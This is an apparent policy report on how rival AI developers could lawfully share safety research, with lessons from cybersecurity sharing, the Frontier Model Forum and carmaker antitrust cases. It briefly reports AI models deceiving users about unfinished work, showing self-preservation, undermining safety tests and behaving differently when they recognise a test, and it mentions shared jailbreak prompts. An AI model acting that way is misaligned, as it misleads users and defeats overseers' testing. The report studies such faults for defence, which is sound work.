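Each firm sends its proposed topics and slides to its own antitrust lawyer five working days before the meeting. The lawyers compare each topic with the scope clause and consider what a competitor could do with the information. They should rewrite vague topics, for example by replacing "Update on B's model" with "why the detector misses false claims about finished work on B's current assistant", which limits the discussion to one fault. They then circulate an agreed agenda with no slot for other business.

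Each firm sends a lawyer and up to three researchers from a fixed list. People who set prices, negotiate with customers, choose release dates or allocate computing to training runs do not attend. AI developers will find this rule awkward because the few people who understand why a model deceives users often work on post-training too. The lawyers can admit such a person for one topic if they record the reason and the firm keeps that person out of release decisions for a few months.

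Participants name only models already on sale. Technical details can also reveal an unreleased model. If B's current assistant has 4,000 activations per layer and B asks for software that handles 8,000, A will guess that a larger model is coming. The engineers can avoid this by writing software that accepts any size. Test dates can also reveal a planned launch, so the custodian who holds the hidden test should set the same dates for all three firms.

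If a problem requires a closer look at confidential material, the firms can appoint a clean team, a small group that may see rivals' sensitive information but takes no part in commercial decisions. Companies planning a merger often use one because they have to keep competing until the deal closes. If the detector fails on B's model for a reason that only B's confidential design explains, two outside engineers could investigate and write a summary, which B's lawyer would check before A saw it.

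The custodian should also tell each firm only its own result, because an average across three firms can reveal the others' results. Suppose the custodian reports an average error rate of 6%, and A knows that its own is 4%. A can calculate that B and C average 7%, and if C later publishes a rate of 5%, A knows that B's is 9%. From 1996 to 2023, US enforcers said they would rarely challenge exchanges of price or cost data among healthcare providers if a third party collected the data, the data were over three months old, and each published figure combined at least five providers, none of which accounted for more than a quarter of it. Three AI firms are too few to meet the five-provider minimum. Mayer Brown observes that the two recent US appeals court rulings on pricing software both depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information.

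### During a meeting

A lawyer opens the meeting by reminding everyone which subjects are off limits and that each firm sets its own development schedule. Holland & Knight says a court would view an agreement to slow down together very differently from one to "jointly invest in safety research while independently determining our development timelines".

One of the lawyers takes minutes, noting who attended, when they arrived and left, what they discussed, which documents they saw and what they decided. All three lawyers approve the minutes within a few days. Nobody records the meeting or uses an AI note-taker, since a transcript could end up in one firm's systems. The same rules apply to group chats and to dinner afterwards.

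Anyone who hears a barred subject come up should object immediately. If the conversation continues, they should leave, ask for the minutes to record when they left, and tell their lawyer the same day. Suppose an engineer from C says her firm won't need the detector until its summer model is ready. A's lawyer stops her, and the minutes record that a participant mentioned the timing of an unreleased product but leave out the date. A's researchers do not pass the remark on to colleagues.

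A company that stays silent at an anticompetitive meeting risks being held liable. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted that a company can withdraw from a conspiracy by acting against its aims and making this known in a way likely to reach the other members. European courts presume that a company took part if it attended a meeting with an anticompetitive purpose and did not openly distance itself. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough to breach competition law.

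### After a meeting

Each firm then decides on its own how to use what it learned. Suppose the researchers discover that the detector misses lies about unfinished work, and A considers delaying its next assistant by a month. Executives who did not attend the meeting should base that decision on A's own tests and write down their reasons at the time. They should not tell B or C before they tell customers. If B and C also delay, a plaintiff will point to the meeting, and A's record will help show that it had its own reason.

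The lawyers should also check periodically that people follow the rules. National Law Review (2014) advised companies that exchange cybersecurity information to review both the design of an exchange and how it works in practice.

### The 2014 statement on cybersecurity

The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission approved a similar pattern of rules for companies that warn one another about cyberattacks. Their April 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* bases the analysis on the purpose of sharing, the nature of the information and the likely effect on competition.

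Companies nearly always share threat data to protect their networks, which the agencies counted as a benefit. The data are also highly technical. A company that receives a threat signature, a string of data that identifies a piece of malicious software, can block the attack but learns nothing about the sender's prices, output or business plans. The agencies therefore thought such exchanges were unlikely to help companies raise prices or reduce output, quality or innovation. Bill Baer, who then led the Antitrust Division, called the matter "an antitrust no-brainer", according to JD Supra's *So, You Want to Share Your Technical Cyber Threat Information*.

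The agencies relied on the one cybersecurity exchange that the Justice Department had reviewed. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, an energy-industry nonprofit, proposed that companies share good security practices and information about weaknesses, and perhaps later about attacks in progress. The department did not object as long as participants limited the exchange to security and did not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation. It added that cheaper security could benefit consumers.

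Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) points out that the statement provides no safe harbour or protection from liability, so customers could still sue. Braverman (2014) notes in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* that it also does not reduce liability under privacy laws. This matters to AI developers because a record of an attack on a chatbot may include a user's conversations and account details. The agencies also based much of their analysis on the 2000 collaboration guidelines, which they have since withdrawn.

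The comparison fits some kinds of AI information well and others badly. The wording of a prompt that gets past a model's refusals resembles a threat signature, but an unreleased model's score on a hacking test describes a rival's future product, a subject the energy companies had to avoid. Mondaq similarly concludes that the statement does not necessarily settle how far developers may coordinate on capabilities or release timing.

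### What AI developers have done

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 goes further than the cybersecurity model by covering "capabilities of concern", such as an AI model's ability to help with weapons or hacking. The agreement limits how members may use what they learn. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and responding to incidents.

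One of those uses is "safety-specific model development", which includes generating synthetic data to fine-tune a model and close a known safety gap. Members may therefore train on what they learn from rivals if the purpose is safety. The scope clause for A, B and C is stricter and excludes training on the detector's score from the joint work.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged jailbreak collections, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum reports that this has improved the safety of their models, but it gives no figures. It says its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, though it does not appear to have published rules for members' meetings. It plans to pilot sharing with developers outside the Forum, which could weaken the complaint that the largest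 companies keep useful warnings to themselves.

Distillation has been harder to discuss. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Two months later, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a House subcommittee. Just Security quotes him as saying that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He blamed antitrust concerns. The two accounts are compatible if the companies were sharing signs of distillation but had not discussed a joint response. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

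The companies had good reason to treat a joint response differently. If they agreed to block the same accounts, a customer could accuse them of a boycott, and a wrongly listed researcher might lose access to every leading model at once. Agreeing to limit releases would be riskier still. But sharing network addresses or hashed prompts looks close to the exchanges the agencies approved in 2014, so members may have been more cautious about detection than the law required. Toner (2026) recommended to the Senate both this kind of threat-sharing and help for companies in monitoring misuse, because these measures also work against other threats.

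The 2025 tests by Anthropic and OpenAI show how narrow limits can make an exchange easier to defend. Each company ran its in-house tests on the other's public models (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Anthropic tested for traits such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, and for skills that could undermine safety testing. The companies used developer interfaces with some safety filters relaxed, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*. They published their findings on the same day, so customers and smaller developers could read them too.

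These limits also reduced the safety benefit. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had already released GPT-5, which it said had improved substantially on some of the problems (OpenAI, 2025). A, B and C could have the custodian test their unreleased models to find faults earlier without revealing those models to rivals.

### Asking the government first

Firms that want more certainty can use one of three formal routes in the US.

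| Route | What it protects | How long it takes | Use by AI safety projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter from the Justice Department | States whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan; does not bind courts or customers | Usually three to six months before 2021, and possibly longer now | No published example found |
| FTC advisory opinion | Gives the view of the FTC or its staff; does not bind courts or customers | Often months | No published example found |
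| Notice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Limits damages to actual losses for the conduct described in the notice | No approval needed; firms file within 90 days of signing | No published example found among frontier developers |

The Justice Department issued more than 150 business review letters between 1991 and 2021, then stopped. It announced on 8 July 2026 that it would resume, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). Applicants must supply all relevant data. The department may decline to answer, and it may change its position if the facts change. Morrison Foerster expects staff shortages to slow replies. The department reviews only proposed conduct, so A, B and C would have to ask before they started. It normally publishes its letters, so other developers would learn about the project.

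Faster answers are possible. In 2020 both agencies promised to answer questions about COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November debate thought "prompt (!)" replies would reassure AI developers and set limits.

The FTC also gives companies opinions on their plans. In 2013 its staff advised a group of money-transfer companies that their plan to exchange information was unlikely to harm competition. If the Commission itself gives an opinion and later withdraws it, it will not act against a company that relied on the opinion in good faith, provided the company disclosed all the facts and stops promptly. Staff opinions offer less protection.

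A notice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act is quicker and is the only one of the three options whose protection binds courts in customers' lawsuits. Without one, customers who win could still claim triple damages. The firms must name the participants and describe the project's aims, and the government publishes a summary. The Act does not cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales unless the research requires them, so a meeting that strays into those subjects could fall outside it.

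MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks and later added a safety test, appears to have filed notices under the Act, but as a general machine-learning venture. According to Just Security, the Act is mostly unsuitable for AI security work, because engineers often need to cooperate quickly without a formal contract. A, B and C will have a contract anyway, so they have little reason not to file. If they sign on 1 March, they have until 30 May to file.

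### Twelve agenda items for firms A, B and C

The lawyers could sort proposed topics as follows. Some barred topics would be lawful in a different project but do not belong in these meetings.

| Topic | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New types of prompt that lead models to deceive | Allowed | Describes a weakness without revealing plans |
| A fault in the shared software for reading activations | Allowed | The firms need to fix it and can do so without confidential data |
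| A published paper on detecting deception | Allowed | Anyone can read it |
| The wording of a prompt that attackers are using now | Allowed | Closely resembles a threat signature, once the firm removes user details |
| Error rates on the hidden test | With conditions | The custodian tells each firm its own result, and the meeting discusses only types of error |
| Why A's detector fails on B's model | With conditions | Only B's current model, and only the named engineers |
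| A dangerous ability that B found in an unreleased model | With conditions | B describes the danger and how to test for it, without the model's name, score or release date |
| Signs that an account is distilling models | With conditions | Technical indicators only, after a privacy check; each firm decides alone whether to block the account |
| When each firm will release its next model | Barred | Lets rivals relax or time their own launches |
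| How to use the detector's score in post-training | Barred | Outside the scope clause, and helps the firms improve their products together |
| A shared 2% limit on deceptive answers | Barred | Commits the firms to hold back products together |
| What to charge businesses for checked answers | Barred | Could lead to price-fixing |

B's warning about an unreleased model will cause the most argument. If B reveals too little, A and C may miss the same danger in their own models, but if B reveals its score, they learn how strong its next product is. B can instead give its test to the custodian, who runs it on the other firms' models and reports privately to each.

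### Whether the rules deter useful work

Just Security's contributors argue that legal review discourages busy researchers from asking to collaborate at all. Smaller companies have even less time for it. Felstead adds that legal uncertainty can prevent collaborations that would survive a lawsuit. Under the five-day rule, for example, if A's testers discover on a Friday that one prompt makes all three assistants hide failed payments, B and C might not hear for a week.

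Defenders of the rules can answer that researchers would have even less freedom without them, because lawyers would have to consider every conversation from scratch. The Electric Power Research Institute got its clearance partly because it promised to avoid certain subjects. The Frontier Model Forum says its narrow scope helps it bring together the teams that work directly on each problem.

Neither side has good measurements. The Forum is judging its own programme, most reports of lost collaboration come from companies and advocates who want more legal protection, and nobody has counted the projects that never started. Meserole's example is more specific than most, but an agenda rule would not have solved his members' problem. They doubted whether they could lawfully respond together at all, and needed an answer from the government or Congress.

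For routine technical warnings, the rules can cause very little delay if the lawyers approve whole categories in advance. A could then send the wording of the Friday prompt to B and C within an hour through a shared channel that the lawyers check afterwards. The firms should log every topic the lawyers delay or refuse, with the number of days lost. If after six months the log shows 20 delayed warnings of one kind and no refusals, the lawyers should add that kind to the approved list.

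## Joint research in the car industry

Carmakers have held technical meetings like these since the 1950s, and few other industries have such a full record of rivals researching safety and pollution together. Some of this work produced crash dummies and test methods that regulators adopted. In other cases, enforcers accused the companies of using joint work to keep better technology out of their cars.

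### The smog case

In 1953 the main US carmakers agreed to pool their research on air pollution from cars, and in 1955 they signed a cross-licence that let them use each other's patents on pollution controls. Sharing spread good ideas, but a company could gain little by inventing a better device if its rivals could fit it too. The Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy* quotes S. Smith Griswold, a Los Angeles County pollution official, who complained in 1964 that the arrangement seemed to guarantee that no manufacturer "would break ranks".

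The Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970) summarises the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them from outsiders.

Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* describes the main example, a "blow-by" device that returns unburned petrol from the crankcase to the engine. It cost the customer $5 to $10, and all cars had it from the 1963 models on. The department alleged that the companies could have fitted it a year earlier but agreed to wait. It also alleged that executives had falsely said they could not put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and had given way only because outside firms had developed similar devices.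 The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government wanted.

The carmakers' own records show that their meetings touched on future products. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) lists hundreds of technical reports that the companies had prepared or exchanged. On 17 December 1968, American Motors, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors each gave the same engine panel a report on emission controls for 1970 models, which would not go on sale until the following autumn. The reports' titles do not show whether anyone discussed when to install the controls, but each company could learn what its rivals planned for the next year. The lawyers for firms A, B and C would bar such plans from their agenda.

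No court ever decided whether the carmakers had broken the law. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment, and the Justice Department settled the civil case in October 1969. Fowler (1971) argued in *Sherman Act* that courts should treat a conspiracy to withhold a product as illegal per se. He reasoned that companies that fix prices at least sell the product, so companies that agree to withhold it altogether should not be treated more leniently. He expected the carmakers to answer that the technology was not ready or would cost too much. A customer could use his argument against AI developers that agreed to delay a model, and the developers would presumably answer that the model was not yet safe.

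### The 1969 decree and its loosening

The carmakers settled through a consent decree, which a court can enforce, and agreed to end their cooperation without admitting that it had been unlawful. The decree, as quoted in OpenJurist's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association*, banned them from exchanging "restricted information", which covered trade secrets, unpublished company policy and other unpublished technical information about pollution controls. It also barred them from filing joint statements on emission standards with regulators. This restriction was unusual because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1961 that competitors may generally lobby the government together. It presumably encouraged a company that thought a standard achievable to tell the regulator so.

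Both restrictions were due to lapse after ten years unless the government applied to continue them. In August 1981 the Justice Department agreed not to renew them, but a consumer group, the Center for Auto Safety, objected. In *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California set the agreement aside because the department had not published its reasons and invited comments, as the law required.

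A year later the court approved a looser decree. The carmakers could now do otherwise lawful joint research on pollution controls and file joint statements with regulators. They still could not agree to delay installing a device or promise one another not to speak to regulators individually. They also had to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement to share future patents, restrict publicity about research, or jointly assess the value of an outsider's patent. The decree expired in November 1987.

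The settlement did nothing for people who had breathed the smog. Twenty-two states, with several cities and counties, asked the courts to make the carmakers fit pollution controls to older cars free or at a reduced price. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) because antitrust remedies must serve competition, and the states had conceded that the harm was environmental. They had also conceded that the carmakers were by then "competing like crazy" on pollution control. The decree may have encouraged that competition, but in 1970 Congress had also ordered cuts of about 90% in several pollutants.

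The same reasoning would matter if AI developers agreed to underinvest in a filter for weapons requests. A court could end the agreement if it was still in force, but strangers already harmed because the filter was inadequate might get no remedy.

### USCAR and the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership

By the time the decree expired, Congress had passed the 1984 Act that later became the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The carmakers then built two lasting organisations for joint work. The United States Council for Automotive Research (USCAR) is an umbrella organisation for many research groups, some older than the council. The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (CAMP) develops ways to specify and test systems that help drivers avoid collisions.

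| | USCAR | CAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Chrysler, Ford and General Motors, 1992 | Ford and General Motors, 1995 |
| Members | The same three, with Chrysler now part of Stellantis | Vary by project, and have included Japanese, Korean and German carmakers |
| Agreements | A separate group for each subject, such as batteries or crash dummies | A separate group of companies for each project |
| Government money | Mostly from the Department of Energy, with the companies sharing the cost | Mostly from the Department of Transportation, with the companies sharing the cost |
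| Ownership of results | Inventors usually keep their patents, and the government may use federally funded inventions for its own purposes | Broadly the same, and the government publishes the main technical reports |
| Where joint work stops | Targets, materials, components and tests; each company designs its own cars | Test methods and common messages; each company designs its own warnings |

In the 1990s, USCAR's crash-safety group helped develop SID-IIs, a dummy that represents a small woman in a side impact. US regulators added it to the federal side-impact test in 2007. Every carmaker can use the dummy to measure how badly its design would injure such a person, and each decides for itself how to protect her.

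USCAR's battery group, founded in 1991, does research much closer to the product. The carmakers set common goals for the cost, life and energy of electric car batteries, and pay suppliers to work towards them with help from the Department of Energy. The suppliers can then sell their batteries to any carmaker. In AI terms, this is plainly capabilities research.

The two kinds of work stayed apart mainly because they had separate contracts, budgets and specialists, and because different federal agencies paid for them. The companies also had no legal reason to describe battery research as safety research, since the 1984 Act covers both. Better crash dummies also do not improve batteries. The separation was weaker for lightweight materials. Another group under USCAR studied how composites absorb energy in a crash, because a lighter body still has to protect the people inside. The results could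 improve both safety and fuel economy.

Joint product research did not give the members an obvious lead. From 1993 to 2002 the three companies and the government ran a programme to develop a family car with up to three times the usual fuel economy. In 2000 each company presented its own prototype, but none of the three went on sale. Toyota, which was not a member, had been selling its hybrid Prius in Japan since 1997.

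In CAMP's first project, Ford and General Motors studied how late drivers brake as they approach a slower car, and used the results to work out when a collision warning should sound and how to test it. Drivers ignore or turn off warnings that sound too early. Later projects developed short radio messages in which cars report their position and speed to one another. These messages need a common format so that a car can warn its driver about cars from other makers. A trial of the technology with about 2,800 vehicles began in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 2012. US regulators proposed in 2016 to require it in new cars but withdrew the plan in 2023, so having a common standard was not enough to bring the technology into ordinary cars.

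Firms A, B and C could not justify shared rules in the same way, because each firm's detector can work without receiving anything from a rival's model. They would have to show some other benefit from using the same detector.

### The AdBlue case

Diesel cars produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Many carmakers remove them with selective catalytic reduction (SCR). The car injects AdBlue, a urea solution stored in a separate tank, into the exhaust, where a catalyst turns the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

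The German carmakers Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to develop systems that would clean exhaust to the minimum standard set by EU law. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*, the European Commission found that between June 2009 and October 2014 they agreed at these meetings not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond that standard. They agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and the distance a car should travel between refills, and shared their assumptions about average consumption.

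These details sound minor, but together they limit how much a car can clean:

average AdBlue use = tank size / distance between refills

Suppose, with invented figures, that the companies agree on a 16-litre tank and 16,000 kilometres between refills. Each car can then use an average of 1 litre per 1,000 kilometres. A company that wanted to inject 50% more, to clean the exhaust better, would have to break the agreement by fitting a 24-litre tank or requiring a refill after about 10,700 kilometres. DieselNet quotes the Commission's finding that the companies had "removed the uncertainty" about one another's plans to exceed the legal requirements. The agreement therefore removed a reason to fit a bigger tank, which was the worry that a rival would advertise a cleaner car.

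On 8 July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. According to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021), the total was €875,189,000, and the Commission had never before fined companies solely for restricting a technical development. Daimler received full immunity because it revealed the cartel, and would otherwise have paid about €727 million. Any firm in a joint AI project could likewise report its partners to avoid a fine.

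All the companies acknowledged their part and settled, so no court reviewed the Commission's reasoning. The carmakers had defended smaller tanks as part of a convenient refilling system, according to CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion*. BMW objected that the case was "uncharted territory" because it involved no agreement on prices or territories, yet the Commission had calculated the fine much as it would for an ordinary cartel. According to the law firm Ashurst, the Commission also investigated filters for petrol cars but dropped that part because it found the evidence insufficient.

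Margrethe Vestager, then in charge of EU competition policy, said the decision was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong", according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition*. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from her department to the carmakers, lists eight kinds of cooperation that the department considered legitimate and saw no reason to investigate further. The last column of the table below gives an approximate equivalent of each for firms A, B and C.

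| What the carmakers did together | Why the department accepted it | Equivalent for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company set the doses for its own models | Shared software for reading activations, with separate detectors |
| Focused joint work on liquid SCR systems | Each could develop other technologies | Joint work on one type of detector, with freedom to build others |
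| Standardised the filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, with no apparent loss of cleaning | A common file format for test prompts |
| Wrote specifications for parts | They set minimum quality, and each company could demand more | Minimum requirements for suppliers of test data |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | One product would suit every car | A common standard for labelling deceptive prompts |
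| Discussed warnings to refill in time | Customers probably do not choose a car by them, and common warnings help people who switch | Common wording for a warning that an answer may be deceptive |
| Discussed a refilling network | They needed one to sell the cars, and shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form | A combined estimate of how much outside testing they will need |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | It was limited to influencing legislation | A joint submission to a regulator |

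The letter gives the department's view, not a formal decision, and it depends on the facts of the car market. Customers may well choose an AI assistant partly by how it warns them about doubtful answers, so the AI equivalent in that row is riskier than a dashboard light.

In most of the accepted cases, each company remained free to clean the exhaust as thoroughly as it liked, but the tank agreement removed that freedom. A, B and C could make the same mistake by agreeing how often to use their detector. Suppose 8% of answers are deceptive, the detector catches 90% of the deceptive answers it checks, and the firms agree to check one answer in ten. About 7.3% of all answers would be deceptive and reach users undetected, compared with 0.8% if a firm checked every answer. The engineers might regard this as a sensible limit on computing costs, but the firms would have agreed how safe their products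 should be.

### The inquiry into California's emissions deal

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California's air regulator to tighten emissions limits on their new cars by about 3.7% a year from the 2022 to the 2026 models. The federal government was planning to relax its own standards and had proposed freezing them at the 2020 level. Within weeks the Justice Department's Antitrust Division wrote to the four companies to ask whether they had broken competition law. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action.

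The European carmakers had privately agreed to do no more than the law required, whereas the four companies publicly promised a regulator that they would do more than the federal government was likely to require. The legal question was whether the four companies had also made an agreement with one another. If each had dealt separately with California, there would have been no agreement among competitors to condemn, but the division would have had a better case if they had first settled among themselves how much to offer. The division gave little public explanation for closing the inquiry, so the episode is weak evidence of what the law permits.

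Officials in the division also disagreed about why the inquiry began. John Elias, a career official, told a House committee in June 2020 that the division's political leadership had ordered it the day after President Trump attacked the California deal on Twitter. Makan Delrahim, who led the division, denied that the investigation was politically motivated.

A state regulator could copy California's approach and sign separate agreements with A, B and C on deceptive answers. The firms would then have no commitments to one another. They would still have to avoid discussing the terms among themselves, and an investigation could be expensive even if it ended without charges.

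### What carries over to AI

Crash researchers can share a great deal because they agree on how to measure injury. The US test for head injury, for example, uses the head injury criterion:

HIC = largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × a^2.5

Here t₁ and t₂ mark the start and end of part of the crash, up to 0.015 seconds apart, and a is the average acceleration of the dummy's head between them, in multiples of gravity. A steady 80 g for 0.01 seconds gives a result of about 572, and 90 g gives about 768, which exceeds the limit of 700 for a dummy the size of an average man. Any laboratory with the same dummy can repeat the measurement. A, B and C have no comparable measure of deception, because their count of deceptive answers depends on where they set a probe's cutoff.

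Carmakers also have a regulator that sets minimum standards. This made the AdBlue agreement easier to recognise, because the Commission could show that the companies had agreed not to exceed a legal standard. No comparable standard exists for deceptive answers, so an agreement among AI developers to limit their efforts could be mistaken for a technical judgement. Even with a regulator and an agreed test, carmakers sometimes cheated. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, sometimes without being designed to.

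The line between test and product is clearer for crash dummies than for most AI safety tools. A carmaker uses the dummy in tests and sells the car without it. A deception detector is more like an AdBlue system, which is part of the car, because it can run inside the assistant. USCAR's separate contracts would therefore help A, B and C less.

Both of the main accusations against carmakers concerned pollution, and cleaner exhaust mostly benefits people other than the buyer. A company that spends more on it may gain few customers, so it has a reason to welcome an agreement that lets everyone spend less. Crash protection benefits buyers directly, and carmakers advertise it. By this reasoning, AI developers would be more tempted to agree to spend less on a filter for weapons requests than on a deception detector.

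The scope clause for A, B and C already leaves each firm free to build and release a better safeguard on its own. The smog case suggests that the firms should also negotiate separately with any start-up that offers them a detector, a rule that needs neither an agreed measure nor a regulator. If they assessed the detector's value together, they could hold down its price and discourage other outsiders from inventing a better one, as the Justice Department accused the carmakers of doing with pollution controls.

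## Scope drift and evidence of pretext

Scope drift occurs when a joint project leaves its agreed scope without anyone deciding that it should. Pretext means that rivals use safety as a cover from the start. Courts treat pretext much more harshly than an honest project that went too far, but both can produce similar emails, meetings and product delays.

### How an honest project drifts

Drift often begins when a project succeeds. If firms A, B and C have a working detector by the third month, they also have a skilled team, shared software and some trust in one another. The team will probably turn to a related problem next, perhaps invented citations. Engineers compare each new task with the previous one, so every step looks small, and nobody checks how far the project has moved from its original purpose.

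Product staff join for a sensible reason. The firms want to run the detector inside their assistants, so they invite people who know how the assistants work. Those people will ask how the detector affects speed and customer complaints, and the researchers will start working on the answers.

The measure of success can change because the old one stops being useful. Suppose deceptive answers fall from 8% to 0.5%. A test with 2,000 questions would then produce only about 10 deceptive answers, give or take 3 by chance, so the team could not tell whether its latest version was better. It might switch to a measure that still shows differences between versions, such as how helpful users find the answers.

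The firms may also stop sharing results with outsiders. At first they withhold attack prompts to keep hostile users from using them. Once the results help sell assistants, the firms have a commercial reason to withhold them from smaller developers, and can still cite security as the reason.

### Twelve months of drift

In this invented example, A, B and C have signed the scope clause but nobody enforces it.

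| Month | What happens | What a lawyer could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The firms share opening prompts, and A's detector works on B's model | Nothing unusual |
| 3 | The team starts work on answers that mislead by leaving facts out | A new topic, though it fits the definition of deception |
| 4 | A post-training engineer from B covers for a colleague on leave, then stays | A new name on the attendance list with no end date |
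| **5** | The team lowers the cutoff in the deception test from 90% to 60%, and the detector now flags 55% of honest mistakes instead of 20% | A change to the test that the evaluator never approved |
| 6 | The monthly report leads with helpfulness instead of deceptive answers | A new headline measure |
| 7 | C trains its assistant on its own detector's score and tells the others that users prefer the result | A barred subject in the minutes |
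| 8 | Engineers from all three firms compare reward settings | Messages outside the approved channel |
| 9 | The firms postpone publishing the prompts and refuse them to a smaller developer | A refusal with no recorded security reason |
| 10 | A product manager from A attends to plan the launch of the detector | A second product role on the attendance list |
| 11 | B mentions that its spring release will wait for the next detector | A release date in the minutes |
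| 12 | A and C postpone releases too, and the firms renew the agreement without a new review | Three delays and a missing review |

The engineer who joined in month 4 should have been given a specific question and an end date, but her presence might have been harmless. Counsel should have acted in month 5, when the team turned the project towards general accuracy without the evaluator's approval. They could have restored the old cutoff and asked for a decision, which might have taken two weeks.

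The firms could not fix the later steps as easily. C was free to train on its own detector's score in month 7, but by reporting the result it invited the exchange in month 8, and engineers cannot forget a rival's reward settings. A court might still uphold that exchange under the rule of reason as joint product research. The delays in months 11 and 12 carry more legal risk because a customer could present them as an agreement to limit output.

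### Telling drift from pretext

In *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), the Supreme Court explained that good intentions do not make a harmful restraint lawful, but that knowing the parties' purpose can help a court interpret the facts and predict the effects. If the research was a sham, a court may find a plain agreement to limit output and apply the per se rule, and prosecutors may treat the agreement as a crime. If the project drifted from its original scope, the firms can usually defend their early work, and the dispute will concern what they agreed to later.

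| Evidence | Suggests pretext | Suggests drift | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Messages from before the signing discuss slower launches or a rival to exclude | Early plans concern deception, and later ones concern product quality | Engineers joke, or write that safety matters more than competing |
| Attendance lists | Sales or pricing staff fill the first meetings | Product staff join one at a time | Few people understand how the models work |
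| Parallel conduct | Firms delay products soon after signing, before the research has found anything | Delays follow a particular meeting months later | All three firms find the same fault, and each fixes it |
| Restraints wider than the aim | The original agreement bans private detectors | The limits grow at each renewal | A short, narrow limit protects one partner's secrets |
| Easier alternatives | Nobody considered an outside tester or an open tool | The firms considered them once and never again | The firms tried an alternative and it failed |

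The rows on restraints and alternatives are probably the most informative, because they depend less on how a jury interprets an engineer's tone. A firm that needs its rivals' prompts to train a detector doesn't need to stop them from building their own detectors. Spending can also help, since three firms that assign one part-time researcher to a project but send executives to its meetings every week will struggle to show that they wanted the research.

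Critics in the wider debate already suspect pretext. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The request is weak evidence of a hidden scheme, because companies with something to hide have a reason not to ask in public. The *Buist* plaintiffs nevertheless rely on it.

### The brand-safety cases

US enforcers recently had to judge a safety rationale in advertising called brand safety, which means keeping a company's ads away from content that could damage its reputation. Brand safety is only partly comparable to AI safety because it protects advertisers rather than the public, but the FTC's cases show how the agency may interpret a common standard among competitors.

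In April 2018 the six largest advertising groups, which buy advertising space for other companies, set up a joint body within their trade association. That September it published a "Brand Safety Floor", a list of content that no advertisement should support. Proskauer's *FTC Focus Ad Deal Signals Viewpoint Suppression Is a Risk* describes the initial categories, such as online piracy and spam, as uncontroversial. The list later expanded to cover "debated sensitive social issues" and, from June 2022, misinformation. From 2019 the groups also worked through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an initiative of the World Federation of Advertisers.

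The FTC alleged that the groups had competed on the quality and cost of their brand-safety tools until the common floor ended this competition. According to PPC Land's *FTC sues WPP, Publicis and Dentsu over brand safety collusion*, the six groups handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion that US advertisers spent on media in 2023, or 52%. The FTC's complaint relied heavily on the participants' own words. An official of the trade association said that the agencies "have to put competition aside" on safety, and GARM's leader told members that the first rule of Fight Club was not to talk about Fight Club. The second remark may have been a joke, but the FTC offered it as evidence of secrecy.

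The FTC first acted in September 2025, when it allowed Omnicom to buy its rival IPG. Its order barred the merged company from coordinating with other agencies to place advertisements according to political viewpoint. Public Knowledge's *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* explains that Omnicom may still use a list that excludes publishers for their politics if a client directs it to. For four years, Omnicom must also report how often each publisher appears on its exclusion lists.

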